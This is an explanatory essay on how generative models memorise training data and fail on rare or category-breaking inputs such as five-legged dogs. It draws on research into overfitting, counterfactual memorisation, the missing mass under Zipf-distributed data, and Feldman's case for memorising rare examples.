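# Out-of-distribution inputs as a test of generative models: what rare and category-breaking cases show about memorisation

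## What memorisation, overfitting and "out of distribution" mean

A generative model is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that learns from a large collection of text, images or video and produces new material resembling that collection. Chatbots and image generators are examples. The term, used broadly, also includes models that take a picture and answer questions about it in text.

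A generative model that answers correctly may have learned a general rule, or it may be repeating what its training data contained most often. Familiar inputs can't show which. A model shown an ordinary photograph of a dog and asked how many legs the dog has will answer "four" whether it can count legs or only links dogs strongly with the number four. Researchers therefore use out-of-distribution inputs, which the process behind the training data would produce never or very rarely, such as a photograph of a dog with five legs. How much a failure on that photograph reveals depends on what "memorisation" and "out of distribution" mean, and researchers use both terms in several senses.

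### The training objective

Take a training set of N photographs. In the usual idealisation they are independent draws from a data distribution, an unknown rule that fixes how often each possible picture turns up. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generators, describes the aim of training as a second distribution, the model's own, that comes as close as possible to the first. Nobody can inspect the data distribution directly, so developers work from the sample. They adjust the network's parameters, written φ, to make this quantity small:

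$$\hat{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\phi(x^{(i)})$$

Here p_φ(x) is the probability that the model assigns to example x. Statisticians call the procedure maximum likelihood. An example adds about 0.7 to the sum if the model gives it probability 0.5, 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, and infinity if it is zero. Training therefore pushes the model to give every training example some probability, which leaves less for everything else because the probabilities must add up to one.

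Language models do this one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is large where the actual next token had a low probability. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that minimising this loss is mathematically equivalent to maximum likelihood. Diffusion models, the standard kind of image generator, learn to remove noise added to training pictures. *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) derives this task from the same objective.

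The formula has a degenerate solution. A program that stored the N distinct texts in its training set, and assigned probability 1/N to each and zero to every other text, would reach the lowest possible loss but could only reprint those texts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a program would make no errors if its training text contained none. It would still fail to approximate the distribution the texts came from, which is the real goal.

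An input missing from the training set contributes no term to the sum, so the objective does not directly constrain the output for a five-legged dog. That output depends on how the network extends what it learned from other pictures.

### Held-out testing and overfitting

To catch a program that only reprints, developers set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and compare performance on the two parts. The reprinting program would give every held-out text a probability of zero. Real models fail less dramatically. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained small language models on news articles and measured how often the model's top choice for the next token was right. It was right 47.6% of the time on the training articles and 31.1% of the time on held-out ones. Accuracy on held-out text began to fall after about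 five passes through the data, though training went on for sixty. This is overfitting: the model fits its training data so closely that performance on new data suffers. (Models sometimes fit their training data completely and predict new data well all the same, which theorists call benign overfitting.)

Held-out testing reveals little about how a model handles unfamiliar cases, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same familiar things in the same proportions. If nearly every dog in the collection has four legs, so does nearly every dog in the test, and a model that always answers "four" will score almost perfectly. With data from the web, the same text can also end up in both sets. Zhang and colleagues found an identical Reuters report about an archaeological dig in their training set and their held-out set. The two web addresses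 differed only in that one began with "http" and the other with "https".

### Why memorisation is a separate matter

In the broadest useful sense, a generative model memorises when its output depends on particular or much-repeated training examples where a general rule would give a different or equally good output. Van den Burg and Williams (2021) show in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* that memorisation is different from overfitting. Overfitting is a property of the whole model and typically appears when training runs too long or too fast, whereas a model can memorise in one region of the data while generalising well in another.

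Suppose a model is trained on ten thousand photographs of Labradors and one of an otterhound, a rare British breed. Removing one Labrador photograph would change little, because the other 9,999 support the same conclusions about what Labradors look like. But the otterhound photograph is the model's only evidence of what that breed looks like, so when asked for an otterhound, the model may well produce something very close to that picture. It would then have memorised the otterhound, even though it had generalised about Labradors.

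Van den Burg and Williams turn this into a score. For each training example, they take the log probability that the model assigns to it after training on the full set, and subtract the log probability it assigns after training without that example. Retraining once per example would take too much computation, so they leave out a tenth of the data at a time. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image model, on a standard set of handwritten digits at two speeds. At the faster speed, a gap opened between training and held-out performance. At the slower speed there was no gap, which many researchers would have taken as a sign that nothing was wrong, yet some images still had high scores. In the most extreme case, an image was a far outlier when left out of training, with a log probability of about −178, but when it was included the figure rose to about −97, roughly average for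 images of that digit. At the faster speed, high scores appeared before the gap did, so stopping training early would not have removed the problem.

The gap between training and held-out performance also fails to detect one kind of memorisation. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of ways an image can vary under the model with the number of ways it can vary in the true data. If the number is lower under the model, the model has overfitted at that point, and more data should help. But sometimes the true data themselves allow very little variation. For example, few pictures would be correct for a prompt naming Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, so a model that reproduces the print has learned its source correctly. Ross and colleagues call this data-driven memorisation, and their remedy is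 to change the data.

They put duplicated training images in the same category. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) instead treats duplicates as a bias in how the data were sampled. The disagreement is partly about what "the true data" are. A model that favours a stock photograph with thousands of copies online is accurate if the true data are the web as it stands, but not if they are the pictures one would have collected with more care.

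### Three kinds of memorisation

Verbatim reproduction is the easiest kind of memorisation to recognise. In the usual test, described in *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers split a training text in two, prompt the model with the beginning, and check whether it produces the exact ending. The best-known recent case is *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found very high extraction probabilities throughout the book in Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and tried to recover the text from a prompt as short as its first line. A later paper from the same group, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), reports that the entire book can be reproduced deterministically.

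Memorisation is harder to define for images, because two images can differ in every pixel and still look like the same photograph to a person. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) gives an example of output that does not count as memorised. When prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, the image generator Stable Diffusion produces a clearly recognisable picture of him that is not a near-copy of any one training image, because the model has learned his face from many pictures.

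Counterfactual memorisation is the change in a model's performance on an example when training leaves that example out. Zhang and colleagues define it, for a training example x in a dataset D, as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\left[M(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \notin S}\left[M(A(S), x)\right]$$

S is a random subset of the data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures performance as the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. The first term is the average performance on x of models trained on x, and the second is the average for models that were not. The estimates come from 400 models for each dataset, each trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. A document's score is the difference in average accuracy between the models trained on it and the rest. A recipe for Chinese pork and vegetable soup scored 0.58,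 which means that training on the recipe raised accuracy on it by 58 percentage points.

This measure and the verbatim test can give very different results. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that the language model OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions from its training data almost word for word. But a reference model, used to show the result without that training, completed 1.2%. Much code is so predictable that a model can match it almost exactly without remembering the particular file. Only 0.5% of the functions passed the counterfactual test, which requires a match from the trained model and none from the reference.

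Text that occurs very often scores low on the counterfactual measure. One stock-market notice in Zhang and colleagues' news data, which recurs with only the company name and the figures changed, scored 0.036, because a model trained without one copy still learns the wording from dozens of near-copies. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). By the same logic, when a model answers "four" for a five-legged dog, no single photograph of a four-legged dog is responsible, and a search for counterfactually memorised dog pictures would miss the habit.

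That habit of falling back on a much-repeated template is the remaining kind of memorisation. The model follows a pattern common to many training examples, although the input calls for something else. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; how is that possible? Friday is the name of his horse. If the puzzle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday, but a model that falls back on the template will still answer that Friday is the horse. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) and *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describe the same behaviour in altered logic puzzles and school arithmetic.

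Image generators have a version of this that is closer to copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, called it a "template verbatim", an output that reproduces most of a training image but changes some details. He found it even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training set. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) traced such outputs in Stable Diffusion 2 to families of near-identical product photographs, the largest of which has 65 pictures of one room with different floorings. A prompt taken from one of these pictures reproduces the shared room but not that picture's floor.

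Most probes detect template fallback, largely for practical reasons. A probe is a test input, or a set of them, built to separate recall from general competence. A verbatim test needs the original text and a counterfactual test needs many trained models, but anyone with access to a chatbot can test for template fallback by changing "Friday" to "Monday" in a prompt. The kinds of memorisation are connected, though. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest. When a model came closer to reciting a riddle, it was more often right about the original and more often wrong about the altered version. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if stored text contributed to template fallback.

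### Degrees of "out of distribution"

Whether an input is "out of distribution" depends on where someone draws the line. In one definition from *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an input is out of distribution when its probability under the training data falls below a chosen threshold. The answer also depends on which training data is meant, because developers train modern models in stages. A programming request in an odd format may resemble plenty of text from the first, general stage and nothing from the later stage in which the model learned to follow instructions. Since many companies do not disclose their data, outsiders often have to guess at the probability. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, argues for replacing the yes-or-no distinction with the question of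 how far from its training data a model can correctly extrapolate. That seems right, particularly as training sets grow, because a broad mixture of sources can make many target domains "less exotic" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Distance alone is still too crude, because inputs can be unusual in different ways. Four pictures show the differences.

A photograph of an ordinary dog that was not in the training data is a new sample from the same source as that data, so strictly speaking it is not out of distribution. Held-out testing covers this case.

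The otterhound is a rare case. The training data may include few or no examples of the breed, but an otterhound has the usual features of a dog, such as four legs, fur and a tail. A model that applies what it learned from Labradors will therefore get most questions about it right.

A dog on a surfboard is an uncommon combination of familiar parts. Whether it is new to a given model depends on how many pictures of surfing dogs its developers collected. The model only has to combine the parts, not change them. Wang and colleagues use "compositional shift" for a harder case, in which several aspects of an input differ from the training data at once, as when a doctor asks about a recent guideline for an unfamiliar group of patients in a format the model wasn't trained on.

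The five-legged dog is a category-breaking case, meaning that it looks like a member of a familiar category but lacks or changes a property that members almost always have. The general knowledge that helps a model with the otterhound misleads it here, because the rest of the picture shows a dog, dogs almost always have four legs, and only the legs show that this one has five. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) first checked that five leading models of the time could identify and count correctly on unaltered images, then gave them pictures like this one. On mammals with an extra leg, the models counted correctly 2.5% of the time. Yet an extra leg changes only a small part of the image, so by most measures of visual similarity such a picture is closer to the training data than a picture of a surfing dog is.

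## How much of a long-tailed world a training set can cover

Pictures of five-legged dogs are a useful test only if the model wasn't trained on many of them. Developers train on billions of pictures from the web, and some of those surely show dogs with an extra leg, if only in badly edited photographs. According to the coverage argument, a large enough training set might leave almost nothing out. Overfitting would then do little harm, because the model would rarely encounter anything its data did not contain.

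### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

The strongest version of the argument is that the data already contain very strange things and a model can fill in the gaps between them.

The essayist Gwern Branwen defends the first claim in *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, a response to the worry that machine-made pictures will spoil the web as a source of training data. He disagrees with people who thought that 400 million or a billion images could not be diverse enough. Anyone who browses such a collection, he says, will find "a lot of strange stuff there", since it takes only one person out of seven billion to make a thing, for whatever reason. Even a hobby that attracts one person in a million has seven thousand practitioners. He also thinks that developers had barely begun to collect what exists. He estimates that billions of good images lay outside the datasets of the time, and that people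 were adding hundreds of millions a year.

Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai course on deep learning, said in an interview in early 2026 that the training data of a large language model are so extensive, and the ways of interpolating between them so vast, that nobody really knows the limits yet. To interpolate is to fill in between known points, as when someone estimates the temperature at noon from readings at eleven and one. But Howard denies that models can extrapolate, which means going beyond the region where there are data. He compares them to a curve fitted to points on a graph, which shoots off in wild directions past the last point. He says he sees this daily in his own research, when a model that was very clever a moment ago suddenly misses the most basic premises.

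The blog post *the it in ai models is the dataset* (2023) makes a bolder claim. It reports that image generators of quite different designs produced the same images if they were large enough and trained for long enough on the same data. It concludes that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". If that were true everywhere, building a good model would be a matter of filling the dataset.

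*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. The paper calls it naive to hope that a very large and varied dataset will make all data "effectively in-distribution". CLIP did well at reading digitally rendered text, which is common in its training data, but reached only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Guessing would score about 10%, so CLIP had learned something that carried over. But a search of the training data found almost no images similar to MNIST's, so web-scale collection had largely missed something as ordinary as handwritten digits. On tasks that the data probably lacked, such as judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, CLIP's performance could be close to random.

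The coverage argument matters because it is a defence of overfitting, and some people believe the largest models overfit badly. *What if bigger models, like bigger stars, fail faster?*, an AI-assisted post in the newsletter Contraptions, attributes to Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, the view that frontier models are massively overfit because they are barely regularised. Regularisation is any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The post reports Shear's view second-hand and gives no measurement.

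There is better evidence for the first half of Shear's remark than for the second. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how to train models when computing power is plentiful but text is limited. Adding more passes through the data or more parameters eventually led to overfitting. The best setting for weight decay, a common form of regularisation that pulls a network's parameters towards zero, was 30 times the standard one. So the usual recipe does regularise too lightly when data run short. But a model trained on each document only once has little chance to overfit, that is, to perform much better on its training data than on held-out data. According to *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was very probably trained only once on nearly all of its data. The remark is more plausible as a complaint about how narrowly models fit the culture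 that produced their data, which is how Contraptions uses it.

*Are LLMs useful because they overfit everything?* (2024), a personal blog post on coding tests, points out that companies have probably trained their models on the public exercises. Someone who only needs standard exercises loses nothing if the model has memorised them. Whether other users lose anything depends on how often they ask for something the model has not memorised.

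### Missing mass

That frequency can be calculated. Sort all possible inputs into kinds, which could be words, breeds of dog or types of scene. The missing mass is the probability that the next input belongs to a kind absent from the training data. Let kind i turn up with probability p_i, and let the training set consist of n independent draws. A single draw fails to produce kind i with probability 1 − p_i, and all n draws fail with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The next input is of kind i with probability p_i. Multiplying the two and adding up over all kinds gives

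$$M_n = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

Hutter, who works at DeepMind, derived this formula as the error rate of a very simple learner. It stores every training example with its correct answer, repeats the answer if the same kind of input comes up again, and fails on anything new. Hutter rightly calls this "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but it suits the coverage argument very well. If a large enough training set really makes generalisation unnecessary, a learner that never generalises should do fine.

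Nobody knows the true probabilities p_i for web data, but we can estimate the missing mass without them. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that one can do this by dividing the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size. This works because, in a sample of n + 1 draws, kind i appears exactly once with probability (n + 1) p_i (1 − p_i)^n, since any of the n + 1 draws could produce it and the other n must all miss. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by n + 1 gives exactly the formula for M_n.

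Suppose a passage of 20,000 words contains 2,000 words that occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next word will be new is 2,000 / 20,000, or 10%. The estimate treats words as independent draws, which is only roughly true of prose. Words that occur only once are common in real text. In the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard text collection, Hutter found that more than half of the different words appeared just once.

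The reason is Zipf's law, an empirical regularity according to which the frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The most frequent word in a typical English text occurs about twice as often as the second most frequent and about three times as often as the third. A more general form of the law lets the frequencies fall faster or slower:

$$p_i \propto i^{-b}$$

When b is large, a few common kinds account for nearly everything. As b falls towards 1, the tail gets heavier, so the rare kinds together make up a larger share of what occurs. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) mentions earthquake magnitudes and financial data as other examples of such distributions.

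### How quickly more data reduces it

How fast M_n shrinks depends on b, and a short calculation gives the rate. In n draws, kind i turns up n × p_i times on average. Kinds for which this number is well above 1 have almost certainly appeared, and kinds for which it is well below 1 almost certainly have not. The boundary lies at the rank k where n × p_k equals 1. Writing p_i = C i^(−b), where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, gives

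$$k = (Cn)^{1/b}$$

The missing mass is roughly the total probability of everything beyond that rank. For b above 1,

$$M_n \approx \sum_{i>k} C\,i^{-b} \approx \frac{C}{b-1}\,k^{-(b-1)} \propto n^{-(b-1)/b}$$

Hutter derives the same exponent with a more careful integral. Dohmatob and colleagues, whose main subject is training models on other models' output, use the same cut-off rank to describe the part of a distribution that a finite sample misses.

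Arithmetic also has an example in which the exponent is known. For two whole numbers picked at random, the probability that the largest number dividing both is k is proportional to 1/k², so b is 2. The answer is 1 for about 61% of pairs, 2 for about 15%, and 10 for about 0.6%. After 10,000 pairs, a learner would have seen most of the answers up to about 78, and roughly 0.7% of new pairs would have an unseen answer. Halving that share to 0.35% takes 40,000 pairs. Euclid's method, a short procedure of repeated division, gives the right answer for every pair, however rare the answer.

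In general, halving the missing mass requires 2^(b/(b−1)) times as much data. The last column of this table gives the result of Hutter's formula for ten billion draws.

| b | Data needed to halve the missing mass | Data needed to cut it to a tenth | Missing mass after 10 billion draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much | about 1 in 110,000 |
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | 1,000 times as much | about 1 in 1,900 |
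| 1.1 | about 2,000 times as much | 100 billion times as much | about 1 in 7 |

If b is 2, the coverage argument is strong. If b is 1.1, one input in seven still belongs to an unseen kind after ten billion draws, and reducing that to one in fourteen would take about twenty trillion draws. The word frequencies in Hutter's book have b near 1, which puts them closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

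Words are a slightly misleading example, however, because their number is limited. The power law holds as long as there are always more kinds to find. When the number of kinds is finite, the missing mass falls exponentially once the sample is large enough for the rarest kind to have had a good chance of appearing. Hutter saw this begin in the book, where the error fell faster than the fitted power law at large sample sizes. A web-scale training set can therefore contain practically every word in the dictionary, but it is much less clear that this is true of every kind of sentence or picture. How heavy the tail is depends on how finely one divides inputs into kinds.

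A more serious objection is that neural networks generalise, so a calculation about a lookup table may not apply to them. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) addresses this for deep networks that learn artificial languages. Such a language consists of production rules, which specify how to replace one symbol with a string of others. When the frequencies of the rules follow a power law, the error of a network that classifies strings falls as the training set grows, with the same exponent as the error of Hutter's lookup table. The theory also predicts that a network needs more data to learn rare rules and cannot deduce them from more frequent ones.

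The exponent is different for a network that predicts the next token, as language models do. Its error also declines slowly, but for a different reason. As the training set grows, the network can detect correlations over longer distances and so reconstruct deeper levels of the language's structure. The table above therefore doesn't predict a language model's loss. The finding about rare rules holds in both settings, but it concerns rules that the common cases give no hint of. The otterhound is an easier case because examples of Labradors give the network some information about it.

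### Combinations

Many inputs are rare because of the way they combine familiar things. Suppose a person can describe pictures with 10,000 nouns and 1,000 attributes, which make 10^7 pairs such as "striped kettle". If a scene consists of two such pairs joined by one of 100 relations, as in "a striped kettle under a wooden bicycle", there are 10^7 × 10^7 × 100 = 10^16 scenes. A training set might have 10^10 captions. Even if every caption described a different scene, the set would cover only one scene in a million.

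Most of these scenes are absurd and nobody will ever ask for them, but discarding 99.9% of them still leaves 10^13, a thousand times the number of captions. Sensible scenes can be missing too. A scene might combine two nouns that each account for one noun in a thousand, two attributes that each account for one attribute in a hundred, and a relation that accounts for one relation in ten. If people chose these independently, the scene would have a probability of 10^−11 and would probably not appear in ten billion captions.

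Coverage looks much better for single pairs of a noun and an attribute. Under Zipf's law, the rarest of 10,000 nouns accounts for about one in 98,000 noun occurrences, and the rarest of 1,000 attributes for about one in 7,500 attribute occurrences. If each caption contained one noun and one attribute chosen independently, even the rarest pair would appear about 14 times in ten billion captions, so the coverage argument would be right about pairs.

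People often write about dogs and occasionally about five-legged things, but they write about five-legged dogs far less often than they would if subject and number of legs were independent, because dogs almost never have five legs. Other category-breaking cases are also rare in the data because they combine features that seldom occur together in the world.

Gwern's point about one person in seven billion does not help with things that nobody has produced. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog post, discusses a prompt that asks a language model for the solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. A model that predicts web text well has to account for where such a text would appear on today's internet. The likely sources are discussions of prompting and some very odd forums, and neither is likely to contain the solution.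 The post argues that a clever prompt can steer a model towards one part of its data, but that this is hard to do for new knowledge because no part of the data contains it.

A good reply to this counting is that a model needs training examples only of the parts, not of every scene. Ten thousand nouns, a thousand attributes and a hundred relations make 11,100 parts. In the same ten billion captions, even the rarest noun would appear about 100,000 times. A model that has learned what kettles, bicycles and stripes look like, and what "under" means, can draw the scene without having been trained on it. Howard's point about interpolation is much the same.

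Counting the parts of scenes that a training set covers, rather than whole scenes, is probably the right way to think about why image generators work as well as they do. But the coverage argument was supposed to show that overfitting does little harm because a model hardly ever needs to generalise, and putting known parts together correctly in a new arrangement is a form of generalisation. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call it compositional generalisation, and give the example of a model that understands "black cat" because it understands "black" and "cat". A lookup table that stored all 11,100 parts could not produce a new scene, so a model that has learned the parts still needs to generalise for nearly every unusual request.

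In an essay, Gwern poses a dilemma to critics who dismiss an impressive generated picture as a copy of something online. If the picture was in the training data, future models can learn from it too. If it wasn't, the present model has already generalised, and future models don't need the extra data. This is a fair answer to people who fear good data will run out, but its second half relies on the model's ability to generalise.

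Defending the argument by counting every possible recombination of the training data as covered makes it untestable, because anyone can then explain a success by saying that the input was inside the data and a failure by saying that it was outside. To make the argument testable, its proponents must state in advance which recombinations a model will get right.

Overfitting can also damage a model's ability to recombine what it has learned. A model that has fitted ordinary photographs very closely may not have learned "dog" and "four legs" as separate parts, because they nearly always appear together in its data. It could then draw a four-legged dog when someone asks for five legs, even if its training set included millions of dogs and plenty of five-legged objects.

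### Why a low average loss doesn't settle the matter

Large language models predict held-out text very well, so their distribution must be close to the true one, but Reizinger and colleagues show that this does not guarantee sensible behaviour on every input.

Two language models can both reach the lowest possible loss and still complete a prompt in completely different ways if the prompt has probability zero under the process that generates the text. Such a prompt never enters the loss, on training or held-out text, so even infinite data would not distinguish the models. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable when it cannot be determined from the data.

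Reizinger and colleagues tested this with a very simple language whose strings, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of up to 256 letters, then gave it eight-letter prompts that already broke the second rule. In a shorter example, abaa, no completion can make the string grammatical, but the model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's. They call this rule extrapolation. A follow-up paper, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), treats it as a kind of compositional generalisation, because the language combines rules and the model has to keep following one when another has been broken.

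The model followed the first rule in 43.7% of cases, compared with zero for an untrained network. The researchers also trained two other versions, each with extra examples of ungrammatical prompts. The version whose extra examples had completions that broke the matching rule followed it 0% of the time, while the version whose examples obeyed the rule followed it 83% of the time. Loss on ordinary held-out strings would not have revealed this difference, because it was nearly the same for all three models: 0.0215 for the original, 0.0223 for the one trained on rule-breaking examples and 0.0199 for the one trained on rule-following examples.

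Because of the extra examples, these three models had different training data, so the comparison does not contradict the claim that the dataset determines everything. The variation between training runs of the original model does. The figure of 43.7% is an average over 20 runs that used the same data and design and differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Individual runs ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%, according to an appendix to *Position*. The models may well have converged on the strings they had seen, as the blog post on datasets would predict, but they did not converge on strings unlike any of those.

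This experiment also makes Howard's view that models can't extrapolate look too strong. The network had never seen a prompt like abaa, and its loss didn't reward matching the letters there, but it did so almost half the time. The language is tiny and artificial, so we can infer little about large models from the exact rate.

In practice, few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. A strange request usually has some very small probability, and then infinite data would in principle determine the right behaviour. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect loss still doesn't guarantee it. Their example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with an idealised distribution of text, p, under which the most probable continuation of a long enough prompt is the correct answer. They then construct a second distribution, q, that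 agrees with p everywhere except after prompts made up of n worked examples. There, q slightly prefers the second-best answer, by a margin δ, and so gets the task wrong. The distance between the two distributions satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \log\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\delta}\right) c^{\,n}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the amount by which the average loss of q exceeds the lowest possible loss. The number c is below 1 because each additional worked example makes a prompt of this exact form less likely to occur in ordinary text. With a large enough n, the excess loss is arbitrarily small, although q fails on every one of these prompts. This proves that such a model exists, but not that training would ever produce one.

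The same arithmetic applies to the dog. Suppose that one picture in a million shows an animal with the wrong number of legs, and that two models perform identically on all the others. On these rare pictures, the first model gives the number of legs shown a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.01. The second model's average loss is then higher by log(99) / 1,000,000, or about 0.0000046. In Reizinger and colleagues' experiment, the loss varied by about 0.001 between runs that differed only in their random seed, which is roughly 200 times as much. A developer who watched only the average loss could not tell that the second model gets the leg count wrong on these pictures.

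How a model handles such inputs therefore depends largely on its inductive biases, the tendencies of its design and training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to these biases, which favoured the rule some of the time in their experiment. With a picture of a five-legged dog, they might just as well lead a model to answer that the dog has four legs.

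## Why models store rare examples and fall back on common ones

In a long-tailed training set, many kinds of thing appear exactly once. A model can memorise such an example or ignore it as noise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why memorising these examples can be the best strategy. The traditional advice was to ignore them, because a model flexible enough to fit every oddity was expected to predict badly. But successful image classifiers, which assign each picture a label such as "bird" or "bus", typically fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, including plainly wrong ones, even when they label only 50 to 80% of new pictures correctly.

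### Feldman's theorem

Feldman treats each label as covering many subpopulations. Pictures labelled "bird", for instance, show different species, some close up, some among leaves and some against the sky. The frequencies of these subpopulations are long-tailed, and the learner isn't told in advance which ones are common. Feldman assumes that the learner cannot infer many subpopulations' labels from the others, so it will probably mislabel each of these until it has been trained on an example from it.

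In one of his cases, a training set of 1,000 examples comes from a world with 500 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a thousand, and 500,000 freak ones, each with a frequency of one in a million. Each group accounts for half of all inputs. About 184 uncommon subpopulations will appear in the training set exactly once, and so will about 500 freak ones. Memorising the 184 uncommon singletons lets the learner answer correctly on 184 × 1/1,000, or 18.4%, of future inputs. Memorising the 500 freak singletons helps with only 0.05%. But the learner has seen each of these 684 examples only once and can't tell which kind it is, so to gain the 18.4% it has to memorise all of them, including the 500 that barely help.

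The value of memorising a singleton is therefore the expected frequency of its subpopulation, given that it appeared once in n examples. Feldman writes this as

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation and the averages run over all the subpopulations. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). The denominator adds up these probabilities, and the numerator weights each of them by α. In the example, τ₁ is about 1 in 3,700, an average over a few useful singletons and many useless ones.

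Feldman then proves that, for any learning algorithm A,

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \ge \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}\right]$$

Here err(A) is the algorithm's expected error on new inputs and opt is the lowest expected error any algorithm could reach. Suppose a training set of 1,000 examples contains 200 singletons with an expected frequency of 1/2,000 each. If an algorithm fits none of them, its error is at least 200 × 1/2,000 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, above opt.

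These figures are close to what Zipf's law gives. For 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples are singletons and that each one the learner gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error rate. Getting all of them wrong therefore adds about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on singletons is right one time in ten, which reduces the added error to about 7 points.

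The accuracy a learner loses by ignoring singletons, the training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation, depends on subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. These are rare enough to appear once in training and common enough to appear again at test time. If the data contained only extremely rare subpopulations and very common ones, a learner could ignore every singleton and lose almost no accuracy.

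Wrong labels don't change the argument much. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should memorise it, even though it will memorise some mistakes this way. But if a Labrador is labelled "cat", thousands of other Labradors show that the label is wrong, and memorising it could reduce accuracy.

In Feldman's basic model, a learner maximises its average accuracy by storing the label of every subpopulation it has seen, including exceptions, and giving that label when the subpopulation appears again. For subpopulations it hasn't seen, it gives the most probable label based on all its other information.

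This counts against the complaint, attributed earlier to Emmett Shear, that frontier models are overfit because developers barely regularise them. Stronger regularisation lowers accuracy when the data are long-tailed. Feldman points to differentially private training, which strictly limits any single example's influence on the model. On a standard set of photographed house numbers, a network trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same network trained without the limit. Research on similar models found that the examples they get wrong are mostly outliers or atypical.

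### A test on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for these effects in real classifiers. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each on a random 70% of the training set. They calculated a counterfactual memorisation score for every training picture from how often the networks labelled it correctly.

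About 32% of the pictures scored at least 0.3, meaning that training on a picture raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these from the training set lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but removing the memorised pictures should have raised accuracy if they were only noise.

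If Feldman's explanation is right, many memorised pictures should each help with a few similar test pictures and little else. Feldman and Zhang therefore searched for pairs in which training on one memorised picture raised accuracy on one test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test pictures (2.9% of the test set). Of these test pictures, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training picture.

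They then removed the helpful training pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and retrained the model. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures that belonged to a pair fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. This accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so memorising the removed pictures had helped almost only with test pictures that closely resembled them.

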